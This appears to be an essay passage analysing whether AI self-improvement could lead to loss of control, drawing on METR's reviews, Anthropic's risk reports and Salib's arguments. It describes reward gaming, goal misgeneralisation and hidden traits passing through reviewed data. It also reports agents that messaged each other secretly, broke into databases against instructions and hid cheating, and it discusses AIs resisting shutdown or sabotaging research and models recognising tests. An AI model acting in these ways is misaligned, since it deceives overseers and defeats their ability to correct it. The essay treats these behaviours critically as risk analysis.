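The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, list two more of METR's caveats. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and the company may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

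Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said publishing it would help others go faster. Mother Jones reports that some critics also question METR's independence, since it needs the company's cooperation to get access. METR does not accept payment for its work, though companies give it access to their models.

Even if the doubling is real, it doesn't show that gains compound, because a single large boost from AI could also have doubled the pace. If gains were compounding, the pace would keep rising. There are hints of this. Staff reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, and newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, although that increase is well within the margin of error.

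METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. Its researchers were not confident of this, because their understanding changed several times as they received more information. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in the newsletter thezvi. His forecast was probably too low, which is some reason to take the faster scenarios seriously, though it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

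### What the evaluator misses

Tests that accept wrong patches and systems that gamed their own scores both support this premise. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives two examples from games that show different ways it can be true. In one, the programmers rewarded the wrong thing. They penalised AI players for getting killed, and the players avoided the penalty by finding complicated ways to crash the game just before they lost.

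In the other example, the reward was right. An AI earned points for opening locked chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one in every training case but not outside training, much as a plausible patch matches the intended behaviour on every test. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Including surplus keys in the training set might have prevented it, but a better scoring rule would not have.

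A system that also changes its evaluator can make such errors worse. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator revised using outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots with each round.

The best objection is that most of the failures an evaluator misses are too minor to amount to a loss of control. A wrong patch for Django is a nuisance, and a system that hoards keys isn't trying to seize power. People can also add a test once they have seen a failure. But failures don't always stay within the task that produced them. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that learned to game their rewards also misbehaved more widely as agents. They add that results like this do not establish the drift over many updates that the argument depends on.

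### Whether people can keep up

The amount of code that agents write has grown much faster than the time people spend reading it, and reading all of it might not be enough. Gong and colleagues describe research on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from data that another model generated, even though the trait isn't visible in the data. A reviewer could read every line of that data, approve it, and still pass the trait on.

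Finished models are also getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

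Instead of reading every change, reviewers can check a sample, concentrate on the riskiest parts of the code and leave the rest to automated reviewers. Sampling works well for common faults. If 5% of 10,000 changes are faulty, a reviewer who reads 100 at random is almost certain to find at least one, but if only one of the 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer has a 1% chance of reading it. The argument about losing control mostly concerns rare changes with serious effects, so sampling answers it only in part.

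People can also choose to slow development. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. This seems to me the strongest objection to the premise in principle, but in practice a slowdown depends on competitors agreeing. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers a period that includes Amodei's appeal.

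### From drift to loss of control

A capable system with faults escapes control only if people can't correct it, either because they don't notice the problem or because the system prevents them. The usual argument that a system would prevent correction is that some subgoals help with almost any goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has reason to avoid being switched off, and computing power and money are useful for most purposes. On this view, a system with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction even if nobody designed it to.

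A 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provides some evidence of what agents will do to complete a task. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes agents that communicated secretly through message boards, broke into outside databases against their instructions and covered up cheating. The article finds little evidence in such cases that agents act of their own volition. It treats AI as a powerful tool that people can misuse, and argues that software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

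Their objection weakens the claim that AI systems have motives of their own. It does less to weaken the argument about control, because an agent that hides its cheating is hard to correct whether or not it has anything like an intention. But the agents in the incident broke rules to complete tasks, which is far from being impossible for people to shut down. A system that people couldn't shut down would have to be much more capable, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that gains compound.

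### Would a system want to improve itself?

Salib, a law professor, disputes Omohundro's claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to improve itself. He accepts the usual case that highly capable AI is dangerous to people, and argues that it applies equally to an AI deciding whether to build its successor. He uses words such as "fear" loosely, to describe systems that act as if they had goals.

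Suppose an AI has learned to value bending metal into paper clips. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, one point per paper clip. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. This is an improvement by the original reward but a bad outcome by the first AI's values, because the successor will divert metal from bending. The first AI can't just copy its own goals into the successor, since they are spread over billions of weights that nobody can read. Even exact copies would compete with each other if each wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself.

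Whether a system would notice the danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and building a successor that shares its goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can do it, and ensuring shared goals is the hardest, which nobody has yet managed. An AI would therefore most likely understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would hold back until it could ensure that its successor shared its goals. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Several AIs might also cooperate to hold back, for instance by showing each other their code.

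Events since 2024 have not matched this prediction. Salib observed that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, and today's models can do so while contributing to the work on their successors, yet METR found that progress had accelerated. His condition means these events don't fully contradict the prediction, because developers assign the work and the models don't decide whether it goes ahead. Salib acknowledges that people might use systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger, but his argument doesn't cover it.

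Editing its own scaffold also threatens a system less than training a new model does, because its weights stay the same. A system with Salib's worries might refuse to train a successor but still give itself better tools. A system that expects its developers to replace it within months anyway may do better by influencing its replacement than by refusing to help build it.

If Salib is right, the result might not be very safe. He suggests that AIs might also try to stop people from improving AI, by corrupting data, adding bugs to researchers' code or producing false results. He presents this as a way AIs could save humanity from superintelligence. But a system that secretly sabotages its developers' research is already beyond their control, so preventing an intelligence explosion this way would still mean losing control of AI.

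### How developers and evaluators judge the risk now

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company crosses it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

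The threshold is relevant to the claim that improvements make later ones easier, but it measures only the speed of progress. A laboratory could cross it with a single lasting doubling of that speed, and crossing it would not show whether the systems' behaviour had drifted.

In August 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that it was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its May review of the company's previous report, METR (2026) had accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but rejected the evidence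 for it, which included a staff survey whose summary counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely.

A separate risk is that models act against their developers' wishes in ways that evaluators miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case partly on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Claude, the kind of model being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

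Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's opinion of that case. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but removed nothing.

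METR judged the risk low because the models had limited capability, which developers are working to increase. If good monitoring had kept the risk low, a more capable model might also be safe under the same monitoring. METR's verdict is therefore good evidence that the models it covered could not escape control, but it provides little evidence about models a year later, especially if progress has doubled.

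It is also unclear what would happen if a company judged the risk to be high. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the third version of Anthropic's policy as a plan that the company can change at any time. The policy lets the chief executive, the chief safety officer, the board and the trust that oversees the company block a large advance in capability at certain points, but it does not commit them to doing so.
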